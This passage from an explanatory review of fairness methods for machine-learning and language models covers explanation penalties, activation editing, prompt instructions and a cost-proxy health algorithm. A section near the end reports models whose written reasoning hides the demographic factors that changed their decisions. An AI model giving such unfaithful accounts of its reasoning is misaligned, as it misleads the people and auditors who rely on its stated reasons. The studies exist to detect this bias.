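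Deleting sex from the Adult data barely changed either gap. Deleting race from COMPAS widened both by about 0.06, several times the variation between test runs. This can happen if the ordinary model's use of race partly offset the effect of its other features. Correlation Remover, a standard method, deletes the protected attribute and also adjusts the other columns to remove their linear relationship with it. On Adult, it reduced the effect of flipping sex to zero but left the parity gap unchanged.

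FairSHAP matches each person with the most similar member of the other group who has the same true label. SHAP is usually used to explain a prediction, but FairSHAP uses it to explain how much the prediction changes when the person's recorded group is flipped. If a feature contributes 0.05 or more to that change, the method replaces the person's value with the match's value. The developer then retrains the model on the edited data. In the paper's experiments, the method changed at most 1.6% of the values, and usually far fewer.

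Bian argues that treating individuals more consistently also narrows the gap between groups, and proves a limit on that gap:

parity gap in scores ≤ effect of flipping + distance between the groups

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between groups in the share of people who pass any one yes-or-no test on the other features. If those features are distributed identically across groups, the distance is zero and the parity gap can't exceed the effect of flipping.

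But the groups usually differ. In the clinic, flipping a patient's sex doesn't change the model's output. The groups differ only in chest pain, which is 24 percentage points more common in men, so the distance between them is 0.24. The parity gap is also 0.24, the most that the theorem allows. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the gap, so reducing the effect of flipping may not reduce a gap that was already well below that limit.

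FairSHAP narrowed the parity gap on average in all seven comparisons, though most of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. The improvement was clearer on Adult, where the parity gap fell by 0.025. The effect of flipping fell by only 0.004 there, so greater individual consistency probably explains little of the improvement. The edits may have made the groups' training records more alike in other ways. Choosing the edits with SHAP mattered, because a version that replaced a similar number of values at random, still drawing on matched people, left the gap at 0.182.

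### Hate speech

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of the penalty. Yifan Wang's team is separate from the Wang team that trained models on matched pairs. They studied online comments from two collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a reasonable ground for calling a comment toxic.

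They tested five language models. They fine-tuned two older ones, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments, and prompted three small chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) to say whether a comment was toxic. They also made versions of each model using standard debiasing methods.

The 16 explanation variants cover the main ways of scoring a word's contribution. Some use the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word. Others use gradients (including Integrated Gradients) or SHAP. Occlusion hides a word and records how the prediction changes. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so gradient methods produce many attributions per word. The team either averaged these, which lets positive and negative values cancel, or took their overall length (the L2 variants), which ignores sign.

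The team measured gaps between groups in accuracy, false alarms and missed toxic comments. For two groups, the gap in missed toxic comments is the same as the equal opportunity gap. They also measured individual unfairness, the average change in the model's confidence when they swapped the group words in a comment, such as words for Black people with words for white people.

These measures can move in opposite directions. One standard debiasing method trains the model on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped. For race, this made BERT's predictions almost independent of the group words, cutting individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But its error rates became less equal across groups. The gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false alarms grew from 0.5 to 5.9. For gender and religion, the same method narrowed the gap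 in missed toxic comments.

**Flagging biased predictions.** Explanations were good at identifying which predictions would change if the group words changed. For race on Civil Comments, the correlation between a prediction's individual unfairness and the attribution to its group words reached 0.66 for BERT, using the size of the occlusion effect. The best correlation for Qwen3 4B was 0.32, from two of the L2 variants. SHAP's correlations were only 0.21 for BERT and 0.02 for Qwen3 4B.

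A method's score on standard faithfulness tests did not predict how well it found bias. The occlusion variant that did best on BERT had one of the worst scores on a test of whether its top-ranked words affect the prediction. This is partly because faithfulness tests cover every word in the comment, while this task concerns only the group words.

Explanations also identified biased predictions better than a language model did when asked whether a prediction was biased. Qwen3 4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and swapping the words affected those 86 less than the rest. Six people rated 48 predictions for bias, and their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 for the best explanation method and −0.08 for the worst.

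The test has limited practical value because it needs a list of group words, and anyone with such a list can swap the words and see directly whether the prediction changes. The correlations also concern individual unfairness, so they don't show that explanations can find unequal error rates.

To see whether explanations could identify the fairest model, the team next ranked ordinary and debiased versions of the models by how much each relied on group words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments. They also ranked them by individual unfairness on the same comments. No explanation method consistently matched this direct measure at predicting which models would have the lowest individual unfairness on the test set. For the chat models, the direct measure gave a perfect ranking. It also often takes less computation than the explanations.

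Neither approach did better than chance on gaps between groups. Even a model's own gap on the validation comments did not predict its gap on the test comments. Differences between these models' gaps may therefore be largely noise at this sample size, and a developer would need many more labelled comments to compare them.

**Reducing bias in training.** The team also trained models with the penalty on group words. The gap in missed toxic comments shrank consistently and substantially for race, gender and religion. The accuracy gap also shrank considerably for gender, as did individual unfairness for race. Accuracy usually fell little or not at all.

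The published figures for Integrated Gradients show that a penalty can narrow one gap and widen another. The figures are for BERT and race, in percentage points, and lower is fairer. The L1 and L2 penalties measure the size of the attributions in different ways.

| Measure | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed toxic comments | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false alarms | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
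| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Each column combines up to four different models, because the team chose the penalty strength separately for each measure. They tried five strengths and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and that measure of fairness on the validation set. A developer must choose a single model, and the table doesn't show how the model with the smallest gap in missed comments did on false alarms. (Two pairs of values in the table are identical, which might be a copying error.)

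This way of choosing the penalty's strength matters to the result. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) found that suppressing reliance on protected features could make models less accurate and less fair. They chose the strength by accuracy alone, which Yifan Wang and colleagues give as the reason their own findings differ. If Wang and colleagues are right, the penalty doesn't reliably make outcomes fairer by itself, and a developer has to measure outcomes at several strengths and pick one that helps.

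The team also checked whether explanations could still be used to find biased predictions after training had suppressed attributions to group words. They repeated the first test on BERT models trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants worked about as well as before. Attention-based explanations did much worse, especially on models trained with an attention-based penalty, and Integrated Gradients also became less useful. Auditors should therefore avoid relying on the kind of explanation the developer used in training.

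The results did not depend heavily on a complete word list. For gender, a few pronouns worked almost as well as 222 words for each gender. But a word list can't cover everything that signals a group. Sap and colleagues had earlier found that hate speech filters were biased against African-American English, and a penalty on words that name groups would not reduce a model's reliance on dialect.

### Steering towards clinical knowledge

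In medicine, developers can also encourage a model to use features that doctors consider relevant. *Joint explainable and fair AI in healthcare* (Shahbazian et al., 2025) turns doctors' knowledge into rules. One rule covers patients with a glucose level above 170, 84% of whom had diabetes. Training penalises the model when it gives these patients a low probability of diabetes.

The method adds the rules to the ordinary loss L:

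L_A = L + Σ λᵢgᵢ + (μ/2) Σ max(0, gᵢ)²

Here gᵢ measures how badly the model breaks rule i, and is zero or less when the model satisfies it. The weight λᵢ increases after each training step in which the model breaks rule i, so the rules it keeps breaking gradually count for more. The shared strength μ also rises if the total violation stays too large. The developer therefore doesn't have to set each rule's importance in advance.

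The diabetes rules constrain the model's predictions and affect its explanations only indirectly. The percentages in the rules come from the dataset, so they partly repeat what the model could learn without them.

The main fairness result is a 13% improvement in the equalized odds ratio for pneumonia. Fairlearn, the software library the team used, calculates this ratio by dividing the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, once for true positives and once for false positives, and reporting the smaller result. A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal rates. Fairlearn also reports an equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two gaps between those groups' rates.

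| Data and training | Accuracy | AUC | Equalized odds difference | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary | 0.747 | 0.716 | 0.340 | 0.327 |
| Diabetes, all rules | 0.786 | 0.757 | 0.340 | 0.317 |
| Diabetes, pregnancy rule only | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.193 | 0.343 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.014 | 0.514 |
| Pneumonia, constrained | 0.870 | 0.847 | 0.048 | 0.648 |

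The 13% is a rise of 13 points, from 0.514 to 0.648, while the equalized odds difference more than tripled. Both can happen if error rates rise in both groups. For example, retraining might raise a model's false alarm rate from 1.5% to 8.8% for one sex and from 2.9% to 13.5% for the other. The ratio between the two rates would improve from about 0.52 to 0.65, but the gap would grow from 1.4 to 4.7 points. The paper doesn't report the underlying rates, but rates like these would produce nearly the reported values. The constrained model also had a lower AUC, meaning it was worse at ranking patients.

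None of these figures has a measure of uncertainty. The pneumonia models used only 2,000 X-rays. The diabetes accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 154 patients. If that was the size, the improvement from 0.747 to 0.786 is six more correct diagnoses.

On the diabetes data, the rules changed how much the model relied on its features but didn't make its outcomes fairer. The SHAP importance of the seven features rose by an average of 37%, and insulin's more than doubled, but the equalized odds difference stayed at 0.340. Using only the rule about pregnancies gave a smaller difference, but this was the best result from eight constrained versions on a small test set, so it may be partly due to chance.

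It is also unclear which groups the diabetes figures compare. The team describe gender as the protected attribute, but the 768 records and their columns match the widely used Pima diabetes dataset, whose patients are all women.

The team's third experiment had more encouraging results. It covered 14 conditions visible on chest X-rays and used a constraint that favours similar attributions for men and women, instead of one that encodes medical knowledge. The equalized odds difference fell for eight conditions, rose for four and stayed the same for two. The average fell from 0.061 to 0.048. For an enlarged heart, the difference fell from 0.11 to 0.03, but for pneumonia it rose from 0.01 to 0.03. These results are modest evidence for aligning explanations between groups, but little evidence about steering towards clinical knowledge.

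Steering a model towards medical knowledge can also make its outcomes less fair if a real sign of disease is less common in one group, as chest pain is among women at the clinic.

### Editing a language model's internal representations

A language model may infer race from a name or a university even if the text never states it. Some researchers therefore edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word. They look for a pattern in these numbers that represents race or gender, and remove it while the model runs.

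Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this to hiring. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for similar texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that the model associates with race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

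v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If white candidates average 4 along the direction and Black candidates average 2, the edit sets every candidate's value to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every word and every layer of the model. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged some models.

Their main test used real résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. In a simple setting the models showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, although every prompt told the models not to discriminate. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

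Editing the activations changed the models' decisions as well as their representations, reducing the differences to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It had little effect on general knowledge test scores, which fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four models and by 3.7 for the fourth. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on models with downloadable weights.

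When the only clue to race was a university, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this preference too, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction from names and explicit statements of race in invented scenarios. So the method can reduce bias from at least some proxies that work by letting the model infer a person's race.

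Removing a model's representation of gender would not handle a proxy that affects the decision in its own right. If a model values a certain programming language, and fewer women than men know it, the model may still value that language after the removal. Because the résumés in each comparison were otherwise identical, these experiments can't show how large the gap would be between real groups of applicants, whose résumés differ. They also have no record of who would have done the job well, so they can't be used to measure error rates.

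Results from medicine are weaker. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. In two Gemma 2 models, they found the feature that best predicted whether a hospital record belonged to a Black patient. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

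Strengthening the feature made the smaller model predict that a patient would become belligerent 51 percentage points more often, and the larger model 80 points more often. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients had little effect. The feature can therefore influence decisions, but artificially strengthening it doesn't show how much it normally does.

Ahsan and Wallace tested this by switching the feature off. They first asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions and counted how many were Black.

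| Condition | Before | With an anti-bias instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit clearly reduced the stereotyping here. But switching off seven to nine race-related features had little effect when the models had to assess a patient's notes or decide whether someone should get pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace measured how much more strongly a model leaned towards "yes" when they described the same patient as Black instead of white. In three of the five tests, the edit did not change this difference. For fibroids it fell by 0.05 from 0.51, and for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03 from 0.18. Such small changes would probably alter few of a model's final answers. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better than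 the edit in four of the five tests.

One possible explanation is that models spread information about race over many features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes evidence that racial signals are more scattered than gender signals. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar result for credit decisions, where steering the model's activations showed that information about race could affect its decisions, but sparse autoencoders failed to isolate any features for race. A direction that spans the whole activation, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, may capture scattered information that a handful of features would miss. But Karvonen and Marks also used different tasks and models, so a fair comparison would test both edits on the same decisions.

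Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may also be entangled with medical concepts, so that removing one would damage the other. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found a similar overlap in models that read images of the eye. In one dataset, two of the five features most strongly linked to glaucoma were also among the five most strongly linked to age. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a model uses age as a shortcut, since a feature can carry information about both. Removing such a feature might make the model less dependent on age, but could also make it miss more glaucoma.

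## Asking a model to explain itself and ignore demographics

Most hospitals, employers and lenders can't edit a language model's activations, but they can all change the prompt. A prompt can tell the model to ignore sex and race, to reason step by step before answering, or both. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested both instructions together on models that assess people for depression.

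### The depression study

The team used two small models that accept both images and text, Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion). The team turned people's facial movements and voices into measurements, chose the most informative ones, and listed them in the prompt beside details such as gender and race. The models received no video.

One dataset has 44 weekly sessions in which 11 people talked with a wellbeing coach. Its labels come from how the participants said they felt. The other has 275 interviews, with labels from a standard depression questionnaire.

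The basic prompt for the interviews told the model to use only the measurements, answer "Depressed" or "Not Depressed", and briefly justify its answer. The intervention told the model to reason before answering and added four rules: rely only on the clinical measurements, ignore gender and race, apply the same standard to everyone, and correct any demographic assumption before deciding.

Because the new prompt adds both reasoning and rules, the study can't show which of them caused a change. That would take two more versions of the prompt, one with only the reasoning and one with only the rules. A version that left out gender and race would also have been a useful comparison.

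Chiang and colleagues conclude that the intervention made the models' reasoning more consistent on the coaching sessions but did not guarantee fairer outcomes. They measure consistency by the explanation quality gap, a name and formula they share with Zhao's team, but they judge quality differently. They count an explanation as good if it relies on specific measurements from the prompt, and bad if it invents evidence, uses demographics or contradicts the data.

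| Coaching sessions | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation quality gap, gender | 0.997 → 0.985 | 0.964 → 0.519 |
| Explanation quality gap, race | 0.960 → 0.926 | 0.940 → 0.414 |
| Equal opportunity gap, gender | 0.071 → 0.417 | 0.086 → 0.229 |
| Equal opportunity gap, race | 0.056 → 0.467 | 0.333 → 0.000 |
| Depressed sessions missed | 4% → 75% | 25% → 33% |
| Accuracy | 0.585 → 0.529 | 0.561 → 0.512 |
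| Cohen's kappa | 0.020 → 0.155 | 0.047 → −0.041 |

Cohen's kappa is agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

For Qwen2-VL, the quality gap barely changed, so there is little sign that its reasoning became more consistent. The gap is also hard to believe, because the first results cover only 41 sessions. With that many sessions, the largest possible difference below 1 between two shares of good explanations is 0.975, so a value of 0.997 must be something else. The paper doesn't say who or what judged the explanations, so nobody can check how these figures arose.

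The outcome figures are easier to check, because the published ratios imply how many depressed sessions each model found in each group. (The gender rows assume that the paper's ratio divides the non-male rate by the male one.)

| Depressed sessions found | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| White | 17 of 18 → 2 of 15 | 12 of 18 → 12 of 18 |
| Non-white | 6 of 6 → 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 → 4 of 6 |
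| Male | 10 of 10 → 4 of 8 | 7 of 10 → 8 of 10 |
| Non-male | 13 of 14 → 1 of 12 | 11 of 14 → 8 of 14 |

Before the intervention, Qwen2-VL flagged 39 of 41 sessions as depressed and was right about 24, the same number as if it had flagged all of them. A model that flags nearly every session can have almost no equal opportunity gap. With the new prompt, it flagged only 6 of 34 sessions, and large gaps appeared.

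Chiang's team suggest that asking for grounded explanations may have made the model rely more on biased associations with particular measurements. A simpler explanation is that the prompt made the model much less likely to answer "Depressed", and the few cases it still found were unevenly spread across groups.

The Qwen2-VL results also cover seven fewer sessions after the intervention than before, which the paper doesn't explain. The team limited each answer to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so a model that has to reason first might run out of space before giving the label.

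Phi-3.5-Vision's gaps in explanation quality fell by about half. Its racial gap in cases found closed because the model missed two more depressed sessions with non-white participants, while its results for white participants stayed the same. Its gender gap in cases found grew, although its gender gap in explanation quality shrank.

Phi's agreement with the labels also fell below chance, and the team itself calls the racial parity "fairness through failure". Phi got 21 sessions right, down from 23, so it probably had no real skill before the intervention either. Only 12 of the 41 sessions were with non-white participants and, at four sessions per person, they probably came from just three people.

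The interview results cover 56 of the 275 interviews, 17 of them with people labelled as depressed. Before the prompt, Qwen2-VL flagged 54 of the 56 people, including all 17 labelled as depressed, so it already had no gap in equal opportunity. With the prompt it flagged 55, and the number it classified correctly fell from 19 to 18. Chiang and colleagues nevertheless write that the prompt gave the model perfect equal opportunity but severely reduced its accuracy.

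For Phi-3.5-Vision, the same prompt raised the number of people flagged as depressed from 14 to 29. The model found two more depressed people in each gender group, going from 5 of 8 and 5 of 9 to 7 of 8 and 7 of 9, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 15. Its equal opportunity gap grew slightly, from 0.069 to 0.097, only because the groups differ in size. In both datasets, the prompt most clearly affected how readily a model answered "Depressed", and the direction of that effect varied.

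The team also tested an explanation penalty on a separate classifier for the interviews, which combined the model's encoding of the transcript with audio and facial data. The penalty discouraged reliance on features that were both important to the predictions and correlated with a protected attribute such as gender. With the penalty, the classifier labelled everyone "not depressed" for both models and at both strengths tested. It was right about 39 of 56 people and had no equal opportunity gap, but it identified no cases of depression. Some versions trained without the penalty also gave everyone the same label, so the training may already have been fragile.

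So the study is evidence that the intervention doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that the intervention made reasoning consistent, and it provides little evidence about prompts in general, because neither model could do the task on the coaching sessions. Larger experiments have tested reasoning and fairness instructions separately.

### Reasoning before answering

Demographic details can change a model's clinical answers even when they shouldn't matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding such details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions.

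Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes triage ratings fairer. They made 12 versions of each emergency patient's record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and kept everything else identical. They then asked models to rate the patient's urgency from 1 (critical) to 5 (not urgent), using a prompt with no fairness rules. For each model, the table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average rating among the 12 groups. A model unaffected by sex or race would score 0.

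| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Reasoning narrowed the range for all four models, but some bias remained. Both GPT models still rated racial groups differently, and Claude 3 Haiku still rated men and women differently, by statistically significant amounts. The team found no significant differences for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers.

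With Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap between the sexes narrowed because women lost priority. Their average rating went from 2.68 to 3.07, while men's went from 2.95 to 3.09. The experiment doesn't compare these ratings with how urgent the patients' conditions really were, so the change could be a correction or a new danger.

On separate records that had reference ratings, step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4o's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.9% on textbook cases, stayed at about 52% on Korean hospital records that experts had relabelled, and fell from 56.8% to 51.0% on American records. The American labels are the least reliable because they are nurses' first impressions.

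In hiring, the benefit of reasoning depended on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks gave three commercial models a description of the company Meta and instructions not to discriminate. When the models answered only yes or no, their interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 points. When they reasoned first, the difference disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) An employer who had tested the reasoning prompt without the 10% rule would have missed the difference.

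### Telling a model not to discriminate

The most encouraging result for a plain instruction comes from lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications, each in six versions that varied the credit score and stated that the applicant was Black or white. The model could reply only with a decision and an interest rate, so it could not reason in writing. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

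The team then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the gap in rates.

The extra charge had no apparent basis in risk. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans with known repayment records, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. Yet when the prompt stated borrowers' race, the model recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers, even after the team adjusted for credit quality.

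The application stated race on its own line, so the model could easily identify what to ignore. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the model sees only a proxy for race. They presented each of 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had denied twice, once with its real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

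These are the average gaps in denial rates for three small open models, in percentage points. A positive number means more denials for the minority neighbourhood.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Each instruction narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen2.5's gap to 6.8 points. A fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap under any prompt, though the examiner role raised it from 0.6 to 1.8 points.

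The instructions also changed the reasons for denial, and not always in the same direction as the decisions. For each denial, the models chose from nine standard reason codes, and the team compared the codes when a model denied both versions of an application. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved its gap in denials. But the model then began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and racial group, although the prompt contained no credit history for anyone.

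The vaguest code, "Other", was the most problematic. The models cited it significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group without an instruction, and in 35 with the general fairness instruction. Applicants who learn that debt was the problem can pay some off or dispute the figure, but those given only "Other" don't know what to change or dispute. American rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial.

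An auditor who checks only outcomes might miss differences in the reasons a model gives. Mistral 7B's denial rates were nearly equal even without an instruction to ignore demographics. But among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it cited "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of the versions with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the matched versions with white neighbourhoods.

In these tests, Agarwal and colleagues sent every prompt in a chat format the models had not been trained on, with the fairness instruction in the opening system message, so that message may have influenced the models less than it would in normal use. The applications also lacked basic information such as credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

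Instructions to ignore gender have also failed in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés, and all five favoured women, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. After comparing these results with a version that filtered out personal details, the paper concludes that the name carries most of the information about gender. Deleting the name is therefore a better first step than telling the model to ignore it, although the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments also responded to the race implied by a candidate's university.

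These studies suggest that an instruction works best when the prompt states the protected attribute outright and the task is simple. However, they used different models and tasks, so that pattern still needs a direct test. Such a test would use one model and one set of applications, and vary only whether race appears as a label, a name or a neighbourhood.

Most of these experiments also compare people who differ only in a demographic detail, so they measure only how much that detail changes the model's answer. Even an instruction that eliminated this effect would not help the clinic, whose model already ignores sex.

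### What the stated reasons leave out

A model's written reasoning may not reveal when an instruction has failed. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave stereotyped answers and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

Karvonen and Marks also found no mention of race or gender when they searched the models' reasoning in hiring tests where interview rates clearly differed. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

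*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic search for such hidden influences. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes features that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature. The model under test reasons about both and makes a decision on each. The method reports a hidden bias if the feature has a statistically significant effect on decisions but the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

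The team applied this to hiring, loans and university admissions with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found hidden biases in all seven, with effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion. When the decision flipped, it mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it described one applicant's debt as too high and the other's as outweighed by good credit.

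Every hidden gender bias favoured women, and every hidden racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. In the mortgage experiments, however, GPT-4 Turbo and the small open models had disadvantaged Black applicants or minority neighbourhoods, so an auditor can't assume which group a model will favour.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related feature in 67.5% of its answers, far more often than the other models. GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. But in the loan task, Grok often noted a person's background and called it irrelevant, and the method counts that as a mention even if the background did affect the decision. Grok's short list of hidden biases therefore doesn't show that its decisions were fairer.

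Training a model to reason didn't seem to make it more open about its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a related model that wasn't. In loan decisions, both had the same number of hidden biases, though not the same ones. All the models in the main comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may disclose more or less.

What an auditor finds can also depend on which text they read. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models questions with hints that could sway their answers. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. These hints had nothing to do with demographics, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that demographic influences may be harder to find. Still, a hospital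 that saves only the final answer may discard the more informative text.

Another approach is to compare a model's reasoning for two people. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in medical cases, measured how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning remained, and found that it shifted in some cases. Comparing reasoning this way can help reviewers find suspicious cases, but two very similar explanations can still end in different decisions.

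Bias in a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five models, and found correlations below 0.6 in most cases. Even a correlation of 0.6 would leave 64% of the variation in one unexplained by the other. A developer who got a model to write unbiased reasoning would still have to test its decisions for bias.

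## When equal rules give unequal results, and equal results need unequal rules

A hospital can apply one rule to everyone, with no mention of race in its reasons, and still give less help to Black patients. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that selects people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. By industry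 estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm did not use race. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The bias arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for health needs. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year, so the algorithm underestimated their health needs relative to those of white patients. Obermeyer's team suggest that barriers to care and lower trust in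 doctors explain much of the cost difference.

A list of feature contributions would not have shown this. Suppose a simpler score predicts $2,000 for each chronic condition and $1,000 for each clinic visit in the past year, and the average patient has two conditions and four visits. Two patients have four conditions each, but one managed to see a doctor eight times and the other only five.

| | Contribution of conditions | Contribution of visits | Predicted cost |
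|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with 8 visits | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | $16,000 |
| Patient with 5 visits | +$4,000 | +$1,000 | $13,000 |

With a cut-off of $15,000, only the first patient gets extra help. Both explanations are exact, and a visit counts the same for everyone. A penalty on matched pairs would change nothing, because two patients with the same records get the same reasons. An auditor who knew about unequal access to care might suspect the weight on visits, but would need a separate measure of illness to confirm it, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results that Obermeyer's team used.

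They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table covers the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

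The paper's best-known estimate is larger: removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients in the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that swaps healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, using health records from the year the score is meant to predict. Those records aren't available when a model makes its prediction, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

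The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The team and the manufacturer then began working on a version for wider use.

Milliman, another maker of risk scores, has since begun testing its own models for the same bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased of the three targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. A hospital could run such a check before training a full model, but it would still have to come up with a better target to compare. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs for the same algorithm. When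 the target is wrong, adding an input can make the model better at predicting cost but worse at finding people who need care.

### Taking race out of medical formulas

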